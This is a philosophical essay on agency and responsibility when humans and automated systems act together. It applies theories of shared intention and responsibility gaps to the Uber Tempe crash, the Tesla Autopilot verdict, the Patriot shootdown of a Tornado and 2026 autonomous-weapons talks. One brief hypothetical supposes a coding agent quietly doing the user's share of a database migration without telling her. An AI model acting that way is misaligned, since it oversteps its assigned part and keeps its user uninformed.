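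1. Anna intends that they do it, and Ben intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions and in line with them, by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if Anna and Ben could carry out both at once. If Anna wants to walk along the river and Ben wants to be home by six, their subplans mesh as long as the walk gets them home by then.

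Bratman's conditions suit people on an equal footing, but a supervisor gives orders. Scott Shapiro has suggested how to extend the conditions to a chain of command. The activity must still be shared, and one party must have authority over the other in carrying it out. The authority must intend the subordinate to adopt the orders as subplans and adjust any other subplans to fit. The subordinate must intend to do so, and both intentions must be common knowledge.

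Köhler argues that a supervised car need not meet either set of conditions. The car may have the goal of reaching a certain address, while the driver intends to use the car to get home. Neither then intends *that they* drive home, so the first condition fails, even though the car works perfectly well. The other two conditions also fail because they refer to the intentions in the first. Shapiro's extension changes how the subplans come to mesh but keeps the first condition, so the case doesn't meet the extended conditions either.

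A taxi ride supports Köhler's argument. The passenger and the driver can both form shared intentions, and the passenger sets the destination and may watch the route. Yet they don't usually drive home together, since he drives and she has him drive her. So even between two adults, a goal set by one party and some supervision are not enough for joint action. A dog handler also sets the goal and supervises, which is one reason the instrument view can explain the same cases as Nyholm's.

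But the argument shows only that supervision is not enough for acting together. Köhler thinks most machines will not need to share intentions with their users, and leaves open whether some could. Bratman's conditions may also be too demanding. A toddler who helps her father carry a picnic basket can hardly have intentions about his intentions, yet they seem to be carrying it together.

Engineers often use a much weaker idea of cooperation. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) defines it as working towards a shared goal by dividing up the subtasks, as when a robot and factory workers assemble a product. The driver and her car could easily qualify. But the paper's examples of agents include thermostats, so a family and its thermostat would also be cooperating to keep the house warm. The definition doesn't distinguish a partner from an appliance, though it may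 be useful for designing displays.

### Agents that revise a shared plan

Recent AI agents are better candidates for partners than a car, because they can write a plan, discuss it with a user and change it. But *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal about legal liability, denies that they share activities with people in Bratman's sense. It holds that current systems do not form "we-intentions", have no normative commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. On this view, they create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity, in which the user believes there is a joint plan while the agent carries out a computation that may not fit the user's goals.

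That danger is real, but human partners also misunderstand each other's goals and can still act together. The denial relies on a 2004 source, written long before machines could discuss a plan. Anyone who shares the functionalism that Nyholm and Köhler assume will want to look at what newer systems do.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies Bratman's planning theory to machines without modelling their states of mind, using a measure called the *intention quotient*. An agent shows commitment to a goal if its quotient stays high from some point on and drops significantly only when the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is no longer feasible. This could be good evidence that a machine intends something, but it would not show that the machine intends that it and the human do it together.

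Suppose a programmer and a coding agent agree to move a company's database. She will clean up the customer records, and the agent will write the new code. She then falls behind. An agent committed only to getting the database moved might clean the records itself without telling her. An agent that intends for them to move it together would rearrange its work around hers, perhaps offer to help, and check with her if she seemed to have dropped the project. We can test for the difference by changing the human's part and seeing how the agent responds.

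On a functionalist view, a written plan might serve as common knowledge if the human and the agent can both consult it and each can see the other doing so. So I would not rule out joint action here. The first condition may be the most likely to fail, on the human's side, because many users just want the work done and don't intend that they and the agent do it.

Formal models of joint action don't settle whose action it is. In *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), a joint action is a pair of moves, one by each party, and a function assigns each pair an outcome that depends on the context. If an AI system suggests crossing a bridge, the human may consider the idea and accept or reject it. If her attention is low, she may ignore the suggestion, and the system may fall back on another behaviour. The model counts this last case as a joint action, although the human and the system share no intention.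 The example does show that the same suggestion can lead to a shared activity or not, depending on whether the human took it in.

Even if an action were genuinely joint, that would not settle who did each part. A driver and some future car might drive home together, for example, and a particular swerve might still be the car's part.

### One larger agent

We could treat the human and the machine as one agent instead of looking for an intention that two agents share. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, defends this view using enactivism, an approach that explains the mind through a creature's activity in its environment. Tomczyk sets aside Davidson's requirement of intentions and adopts three conditions from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms, such as staying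 alive. A person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of her tremors because, although they come from inside her, they don't serve any norm of hers.

Tomczyk argues that a person and a device can meet these conditions together if each continually affects the other. Someone using a computer program to solve a problem acts on what it shows her, and it responds to what she does. The intention and responsibility are hers, but the processes that carry out the task take place in both her and the program.

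The shared steering wheel fits this description well, since driver and motor each respond to the other. The original swerve fits much less well, because the driver sees what the car is doing but, with her hands in her lap, has no effect on it.

Tomczyk accepts that observers with different purposes may draw the larger agent's boundary in different places, and discusses a newborn kitten whose mother moves it closer to keep it warm. The kitten alone is not the agent, because something outside it causes the movement. But Fred Cummins points out that if we treat the whole cat family as one system, the movement comes from within, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. Similarly, we could draw the boundary around the car, around the car and driver, or around both and the company that supplies the maps, and get a different agent each time.

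Tomczyk could reply that the requirement of continual mutual influence excludes most of these groupings. But if the intention stays with the human anyway, learning that the driver and car together swerved doesn't tell us whether the driver did. *Behind the Paper*, a post introducing an article on human–AI "co-agency", goes further and proposes understanding responsibility through the whole structure of people, institutions and technology that makes an AI system's apparent initiative possible. Such structures matter, but they also make a bus driver's work possible, and we can still say that the bus driver turned left.

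*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which autonomy is genuinely shared only when the machine's computing power combines with human attentiveness and the people affected can hold someone to account. Parks compares a good AI system to a prosthesis. A system that detects a cyclist in a driver's blind spot, for example, extends her attention. But a prosthetic limb is valuable because it restores its wearer's agency, not because it can act independently.

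The comparison with a prosthetic leg does not really support a combined agent, since the person is the one who walks. Parks's best cases seem to fit the instrument view. Also, if accountability is part of shared autonomy, we would have to find out who answers for an action before we could say whether the autonomy behind it was shared.

Organisations provide a stronger argument for combined agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that an organisation's procedures can lead it to a decision that none of its members directly supports. Suppose two engineers and a computer program have to decide whether to stop a production line. Their rule is to stop it only if the warning is real, the fault is dangerous, and the repair can't wait. They vote on each point separately.

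| Member | Is the warning real? | Is the fault dangerous? | Is the repair urgent? | Would this member stop the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule says stop |

All three members would have kept the line running, but their procedure stopped it. None of them individually decided to stop it, but it would be odd to say that nobody did, because they adopted the procedure to make such decisions. It seems natural to say that the group stopped the line.

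Treating the parties as a combined agent is therefore justified when they have a procedure for turning their separate judgements into one decision and acting on it. The driver and her car have none. Their shared wheel averages two pulls, which is a little like voting, but the collision with the crate served no aim of the driver, the software or the pair.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also suggest treating a partly autonomous machine and its operators as one system. They want the whole system to behave as if it responded to moral reasons, a practical goal that engineers can pursue without deciding whether the system is an agent.

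### Nobody's action

Suppose the driver was looking at her phone when the car misclassified the strip of tar as the edge of the lane and swerved. She wasn't guiding the swerve, and it suited her only by luck. If the steering system is not an agent, then the swerve was nobody's action, only an event with causes and effects, like a landslide.

Frankfurt's example of the widening pupils shows that a movement can serve a purpose without being anyone's action. So the swerve isn't necessarily an action just because, unlike a landslide, it served to keep the car in its lane. If someone insists that the steering system is an agent, the swerve becomes the machine's action, and the driver still has no better claim to it.

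The more pressing worry is that nobody will have to answer for an action that isn't anyone's. Nyholm describes Robert Sparrow's version of this worry for autonomous weapons. The programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon does, the commanders' orders don't determine what it does, and the weapon itself can't suffer punishment. So it seems we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They then argue that this definition contradicts itself:

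1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be fitting when there is nobody to blame.

The argument works against their definition, but not against a looser one under which blame only *seems* fitting. It is coherent for a bereaved family to feel certain that someone must be to blame, investigate thoroughly, and find no one.

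Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the family's feeling is mistaken. In their account, people infer blame from harm too quickly, often by imagining that a human adult had done what the machine did. A small child may be a better comparison, and we don't blame small children. People also overlook *indirect* blame, such as the drunk driver's blame for getting into his car.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to what a system does, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, to show where indirect blame may fall. In one example, the safety managers of an industrial plant neglect some crucial measures, a machine fails, and a worker is injured. The operators have an excuse, because safety was not their job, but the managers are indirectly to blame. A fully self-driving car has only enablers. If it crashes because its engineers were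 negligent, they are to blame even though they were not present.

Under the fourth answer, the crash may be nobody's action, but the engineers' negligence still led to it.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the real problem is a *control gap*. A machine has one if its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to imitate. For example, a drunk driver and a sober driver dazzled by the sun may have similar accidents, but only the drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A control gap can exist without causing harm. A car that mistakes tar for the edge of the lane has one whenever it is on the road, even when the mistake happens to save a cyclist.

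The people who make and regulate such machines have a duty to close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest giving operators meaningful control, adding safety barriers, or restricting where the machine can go, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Turning the machine into a full moral agent would also work, but nobody knows how to do that.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes dividing the idea of a responsibility gap in two. In an *epistemic responsibility gap*, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a *control misalignment*, the wrong parties have control, or have the wrong amount of it. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. For example, better records might show which of a car's suppliers was negligent, but they would not give a driver more time to brake.

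### Answering without being at fault

Sometimes a person is hurt even though everyone took proper care. Köhler would call this an accident, for which no one is responsible. The injured person may still want somebody to explain what happened, and Baum and colleagues argue that somebody usually owes an explanation. They call this *strict moral answerability*, developing an idea of Maximilian Kiener's. A person is answerable if others can properly demand her reasons, and strictly so if this doesn't depend on her being at fault.

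A person who is answerable for an action is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. When students complain about their declined meetings, the research leader might *justify* the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. Or she might *excuse* it by admitting that her instructions were flawed but explaining that she could not reasonably have known this.

The only people who may demand an answer from her are those whose interests her role requires her to protect, such as the student who lost his supervision or the colleague whose manuscript leaked. They may demand one even if nobody can reconstruct why the software did what it did.

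Baum and colleagues consider an objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only for what they had an opportunity to respond to. If the leak was unforeseeable, the research leader had no opportunity to prevent it. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm.

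The reply is good when the *kind* of harm was familiar and only how it came about was surprising. It is weaker when no one had imagined that kind of harm, since it is hard to take precautions against the inconceivable. Baum and colleagues limit strict answerability to harms that the person's role requires her to guard against, which excludes many such cases but perhaps not all.

More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with less for each person when more people share it. If the car swerves and knocks down a pedestrian, the driver may owe the pedestrian an account, because guarding against collisions is part of a driver's role. That account may be as short as "I was watching, and there was no time". The manufacturer may owe the pedestrian an account too. Both may owe one even if the swerve was nobody's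 action.

Such an answer will not satisfy everyone. Nyholm cites John Danaher's worry about a *retribution gap*, in which people badly want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves it. An explanation from a blameless driver doesn't satisfy that desire, and arguably nothing should. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should pay compensation.

### What each answer needs

Like the earlier tests, the table applies to one description of the outcome at a time.

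| Answer | What must be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The human did it, with the machine as an instrument | Her intention covers the outcome under this description and leads to it without deviance. For a step the machine chose, she must also have been guiding it. | What she said or wrote beforehand. A change in her aim changes the outcome, or she notices and corrects an error in time. |
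| The human did it, with the machine as a proxy | The act is one that people can perform through others, such as refusing or buying. She gave the machine that role, and the act falls within it. | Her instructions and permissions, and what the people on the receiving end could reasonably assume. |
| They did it together | Both intend that they do it, their subplans mesh, and both know this. A weaker standard may be enough, but it must exclude thermostats. | The machine keeps to the common goal, adjusts its part when she changes hers, and doesn't simply take over her part. She regards the task as theirs. |
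| A combined agent did it | Human and machine influence each other continually or have a procedure for reaching one decision, and the outcome serves an aim of the whole. | The procedure explains a decision that neither party's own judgement explains. The boundary of the agent doesn't shift with the observer's purposes. |
| Nobody did it | No human intended it in the right way or guided it, no combined agent did it, and the machine is not an agent. | Logs show that a fault produced the outcome by luck, or that two aims cancelled out. The human was not watching or had no time to act. |

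## Three real cases judged step by step

The driver and the cyclist are invented, so we could decide what she saw and what she wanted. When someone has really died, investigators have to work these things out from logs, videos and interviews, and there is much more pressure to blame somebody. The three cases are the crash of a self-driving test car in Arizona, the crash of a car with driver assistance in Florida, and a missile launch during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In each, a person could, at least in principle, have prevented the outcome but didn't.

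### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

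| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other". The system predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | 45 | The system classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her. |
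| 1.2 | 43 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the system began to withhold braking. |
| 0.2 | 41 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turned the wheel. |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was preparing for a right turn further on, not in response to Herzberg.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the object's past positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared, and never detected that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

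Uber deliberately withheld hard braking because its engineers were worried about false alarms. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the safety driver to act. It did not tell her when this delay began. If permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

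When the second began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, by the stopping formula used earlier. Uber's software could not have slowed the car nearly that much, because it also limited how quickly braking could build up.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

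While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat, Newsday (2023) reports.

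### Whose action was the collision in Tempe?

"The crash" could refer to running the test route, looking down, continuing at 44 mph, or hitting Herzberg. Nobody intended to hit Herzberg. Vasquez did intend to run the test route, and she looked down intentionally, whichever account of the phones is correct. She had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had left the details of the driving to the software, so she probably had no intention about the car's path in those seconds.

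Vasquez's intention to run the test led in an ordinary way to the car being on that road. That does not make the collision her intentional action, because she had no intention that the collision could fulfil. The engineers intended the car to hold off braking in situations of this sort, and it did so for the reason they had built it to. That second of inaction fulfilled a human intention without any deviance in the causal path. But the engineers formed that intention about a type of situation rather than this particular one, so they are in the same position as the engineer who was asleep when her car swerved.

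The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track watched the road but didn't realise that they had to act. Vasquez wasn't watching the road, though the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. So she was able to intervene for part of the approach, but she wasn't ready to. In Carter's thin sense of "prepared", she was guiding the car as long as she could have looked up and braked. That is hard to accept, because 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. If guidance also requires attention, as Hendrickx argues, she was not guiding the car.

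The system clearly fails the tracking test. It detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but its response depended on the label it had given her, not on the fact that a person was in the road. Tracing is harder to judge. People at Uber understood the braking rule, since they had written it. But the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations had taken on the role without experience in safety management. The case probably passes on the lenient reading of tracing, but the NTSB's findings give little reason to think anyone at Uber met the strict one.

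Hitting Herzberg was therefore nobody's action, unless the driving system counts as an agent. Vasquez's action was looking away, and Uber's engineers created the braking rule.

Nyholm would instead say that the car and the humans were driving down the road together. Köhler would call the car an instrument, but would still have to say whose. It was more plausibly Uber's than Vasquez's, since Uber was testing its software and Vasquez was there as part of the test.

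Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea agreement was a compromise rather than a philosophical judgment, but it fits the tests rather well. Endangerment means exposing someone to a serious risk, which Vasquez did by looking away, and a person can do that without performing the act that kills.

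### The Autopilot crash in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

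Vasquez was not touching the controls, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that this overrode Autopilot's control of the speed and prevented it from braking. The software was still steering. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in the way.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a major vindication of the claim that the car was defective. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

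Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

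### Whose action was driving through the intersection?

McGee intended to find his phone and, presumably, to keep driving. He didn't intend to go through the intersection without stopping, let alone hit anyone.

The causal path depends on what McGee's foot was doing. If he was pressing the accelerator to keep his speed up, he was intentionally driving fast, and driving through the intersection was the same action under a description he hadn't thought of. Davidson would treat it like spilling the coffee, as something McGee did unintentionally. But if his weight shifted onto the pedal as he bent down, the extra pressure wasn't his action, just as a spill isn't the drinker's action when somebody jiggles his hand.

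McGee wasn't guiding the car through the intersection in any sense that requires attention. He could easily have braked, but he was looking at the floor. Yet it seems true that he drove through the intersection, which is awkward for anyone who wants guidance to replace the causal theory. A defender of guidance could say that he was guiding his foot, and with it the car's speed, but not its position relative to the intersection. That seems right, but we still need the causal theory to explain why going through the intersection was something he did.

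The parked SUV gave McGee a strong reason to stop, and the car failed to track it. On Tesla's account, the car was responding to McGee's foot on the accelerator. In the story about John and the wreck, the car disabled his accelerator and pulled over, whereas McGee's accelerator overrode the car. Neither rule is right in every case, since drivers sometimes need to override a machine that is braking for no reason. But a car that lets a pedal overrule everything else tracks the driver's movements rather than his reasons.

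Tracing leads to both people at Tesla and McGee. The people at Tesla knew what Autopilot couldn't do and could foresee that drivers would rely on it too much. McGee knew that he was answerable for the driving, but on his own testimony he misunderstood the car.

So driving through the intersection was probably McGee's unintentional action, with the software as an instrument that steered. If his foot had slipped, it would be closer to nobody's action, though he would still be to blame for taking his eyes off the road.

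### Does a percentage of fault measure a share of guidance?

The jury's figures don't measure how much of the driving each party did, as a small change to the facts shows.

Suppose Tesla had given drivers a warning nobody could miss, McGee had ignored it, and everything else had happened as it did. A jury might then have found him entirely at fault. But his foot and the software would still have contributed to the car's movement in the same way, so the fault would have shifted without a change in the guidance.

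Suppose McGee's foot had been off the accelerator and the software had set the speed to 62 mph by itself. He would have had no influence over the speed, but the jury might still have blamed him about as much, because he would still have been looking for his phone.

Percentages of fault also have to add up to 100, unlike shares of guidance. Nobody was guiding the car in relation to the parked SUV, so everyone's share of that guidance was zero. The software did the steering but got no percentage of fault, because the jury couldn't hold software responsible. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for decisions its staff had made well before the crash.

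The figures come closer to measuring how badly each party failed in its duties to other people and how much that failure mattered to the outcome, which makes them useful evidence about blame. They also fit the distinction Veluwenkamp and Hindriks draw between operators and enablers, because a jury can find both at fault for the same death. CBT News reports that Tesla argued McGee alone was at fault, but even if the appeal court agrees, that won't show that he was steering.

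### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot it down. Both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry in 2004.

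As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew had the system send the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The board found several things wrong before anyone in the battery made a decision:

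- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the crew of the aircraft would have had no warning of this. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of query it could have used.
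- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had.
- Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

The crew took whatever was producing the symbol to be a missile, and they intended to destroy it. Hamlet made the same kind of mistake when he stabbed through the tapestry.

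The missile hit the object they had aimed it at, so the path from their intention to the hit was not deviant. The mistake was in the belief that led them to form the intention. Tests for deviance cover what happens after a person has made up her mind, so they can't detect the influence of a machine that acts earlier, by identifying what she is looking at. Unlike the machines in the two car crashes, which came between the human and the outcome, this one affected what the humans believed when they decided.

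The crew rate higher on guidance than either driver because they were paying attention and could have held their fire, but they had no way of telling that they should.

Tracking fails much as it did for the classifier that had learned to detect snow. A friendly jet coming in to land could meet the criteria for a missile, so the classification would have been the same whether or not there was a threat. Tracing leads to the people who set the criteria and planned the training rather than to the crew, though it is unclear whether any one of them knew how the criteria and the training would work together.

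Of the three outcomes, this one most clearly belongs to a human. Shooting down the Tornado was the crew's action, intentional under the description "firing at that track" and unintentional under "firing at a British aircraft". Mele and Moser's condition gives the same result, because killing allies was not part of the crew's plan. We can explain the decision quite well by the computer's classification, without treating crew and computer as a combined agent, though someone might prefer to do so because they had a procedure for reaching one decision.

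### What the approval contributed

The crew's decision made a causal difference, because there would have been no launch without it. It also met Article 36's requirement that a human start each attack by a positive action.

The crew's check didn't distinguish missiles from aircraft. They relied on the screen, which would have shown the same symbol if the object had really been an anti-radiation missile. Their query would also have gone unanswered, and they would have fired. A human check catches a machine's errors only if the human has information that doesn't come from the machine, or can interpret the machine's information better than it can. The identification query was supposed to provide such information, but it failed at the same time as the classification.

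However, the crew could have delayed firing. According to the board, the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the threat had been real, and nobody had trained the crew to expect false alarms. But the case suggests that a human who can't judge a classification may still be useful if she can get the system to classify the target again.

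Article 36 also wanted operators to know why the system has flagged an object as a target, which addresses this problem better. The Patriot crew knew that the computer had classified the object as a missile, but apparently not how easily it could make that classification.

### What states decided in November 2026

Article 36 took the phrase "meaningful human control" to Geneva in 2013, and talks about how much human control such weapons need have continued there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By the end of 2025, the states' working draft no longer used the phrase. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version from the convention's group of governmental experts, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Al-Monitor (2026) describes this judgement and control as a measure to ensure that the weapons comply with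 the laws of war.

The change has some merit because "judgement" seems to require more than a button press, so a crew that can only repeat a computer's classification might not satisfy it. But "context-appropriate" lets each state decide how much control a context calls for.

Paragraph 36 of an August 2026 draft contained the requirement and four practical measures for carrying it out. The International Committee of the Red Cross singled out those measures as useful guidance (ICRC, 2026), and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control was no longer in the text. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress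 made in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The report does contain an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that much depends on the word "capable". Read literally, it could cover separate sensors and computers merely because they might contribute to such an attack.

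The Patriot also has an automatic mode, so on the literal reading it may count as an autonomous weapon even when a crew approves each launch. If the description depends instead on how people are using the system, the Patriot would no longer fit it when the crew approves each launch. Whether the rules applied would then depend on an approval that did nothing to distinguish a missile from an aircraft.

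The convention's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Under a proposal from the Peruvian ambassador, states would have negotiated a treaty text by 2028. In October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on such weapons. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took that vote as evidence of broad political support for international controls.

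In the early hours of Saturday, the states at the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not agree to negotiate. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still had the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The instrument has no settled content and may never be binding, and because the convention works by consensus, any state can block it. Løvold favours a treaty and is plainly disappointed, but the law professor Andreas Ziegler describes the outcome similarly. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), he reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

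States have therefore not agreed on any binding wording for the human control that these weapons require.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" was the wrong word from the start. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who manage every detail. They expect the human's role to move from control to command as machines become more capable.

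They start from Australian military doctrine, in which control mostly means carrying out orders. Command is broader and consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Their model is *mission command*, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept. Her subordinates then decide for themselves how to achieve that result within those limits.

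This accurately describes what many supervisors do. A commander's intent is a distal intention written down for others to act on, and it has much in common with Baum and colleagues' normative agenda. The description also draws attention to the worst decisions in the Patriot case, which concerned criteria, training and equipment.

The criticism of control is less convincing. It applies fairly well to Article 36's requirements, but not to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which never required anyone to manage details.

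Mission command works because subordinates understand the commander's intent and can answer for how they used their initiative. If a machine can't answer for its choices, nobody below the commander will. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several their answer is "Yes and No", depending on the context.

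Command does not make the machine's attacks the commander's own actions either. Like the couple who hired a builder, a commander who gives a machine its mission has a good claim to the mission as a whole but a much weaker claim to each attack. That may be acceptable as long as nobody uses "command" to suggest that a human decided on each target.

### Presence, approval and the nearest human

Uber treated Vasquez's presence as a safeguard. Its software left emergencies to the person in the driver's seat, and its rules required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. But Uber rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras it had pointed at its drivers, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB says that people monitor automation very poorly, and do worse the less often the automation fails. Uber's cars had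 covered that route about 50,000 times. To count someone in the seat as guiding the car, Uber needed evidence, which it had the means to get, that she was watching and could respond in time.

The Patriot crew approved an attack on what they thought was a missile. A log might record that a human authorised the engagement, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that a human had chosen to attack the aircraft. Anyone using an approval as evidence of intention should find out what the person thought she was approving and what would have made her refuse. If nothing she could have seen would have made her refuse, her approval is very weak evidence of any intention beyond pressing the button.

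When a system fails, a human operator who had only limited control over it often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

Tempe seems to partly fit Elish's idea. Only Vasquez, who was in the car, was prosecuted, and one of her lawyers told the court that, once Uber had put her there without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". But the idea applies best to operators who couldn't have done much, and an attentive driver could probably have saved Herzberg. It seems fair to say that Vasquez deserved some of the blame and also bore Uber's share of the criminal liability, if it had one. The NTSB named her inattention as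 the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

The Florida jury avoided the crumple zone by holding Tesla partly responsible along with McGee. The board of inquiry looked beyond the crew who fired the missile and examined the criteria, the training and the missing radio equipment. But an investigation can also overlook the nearest human. If investigators had found only that Uber's software was badly designed, they would have missed that the safety driver was looking at a phone.
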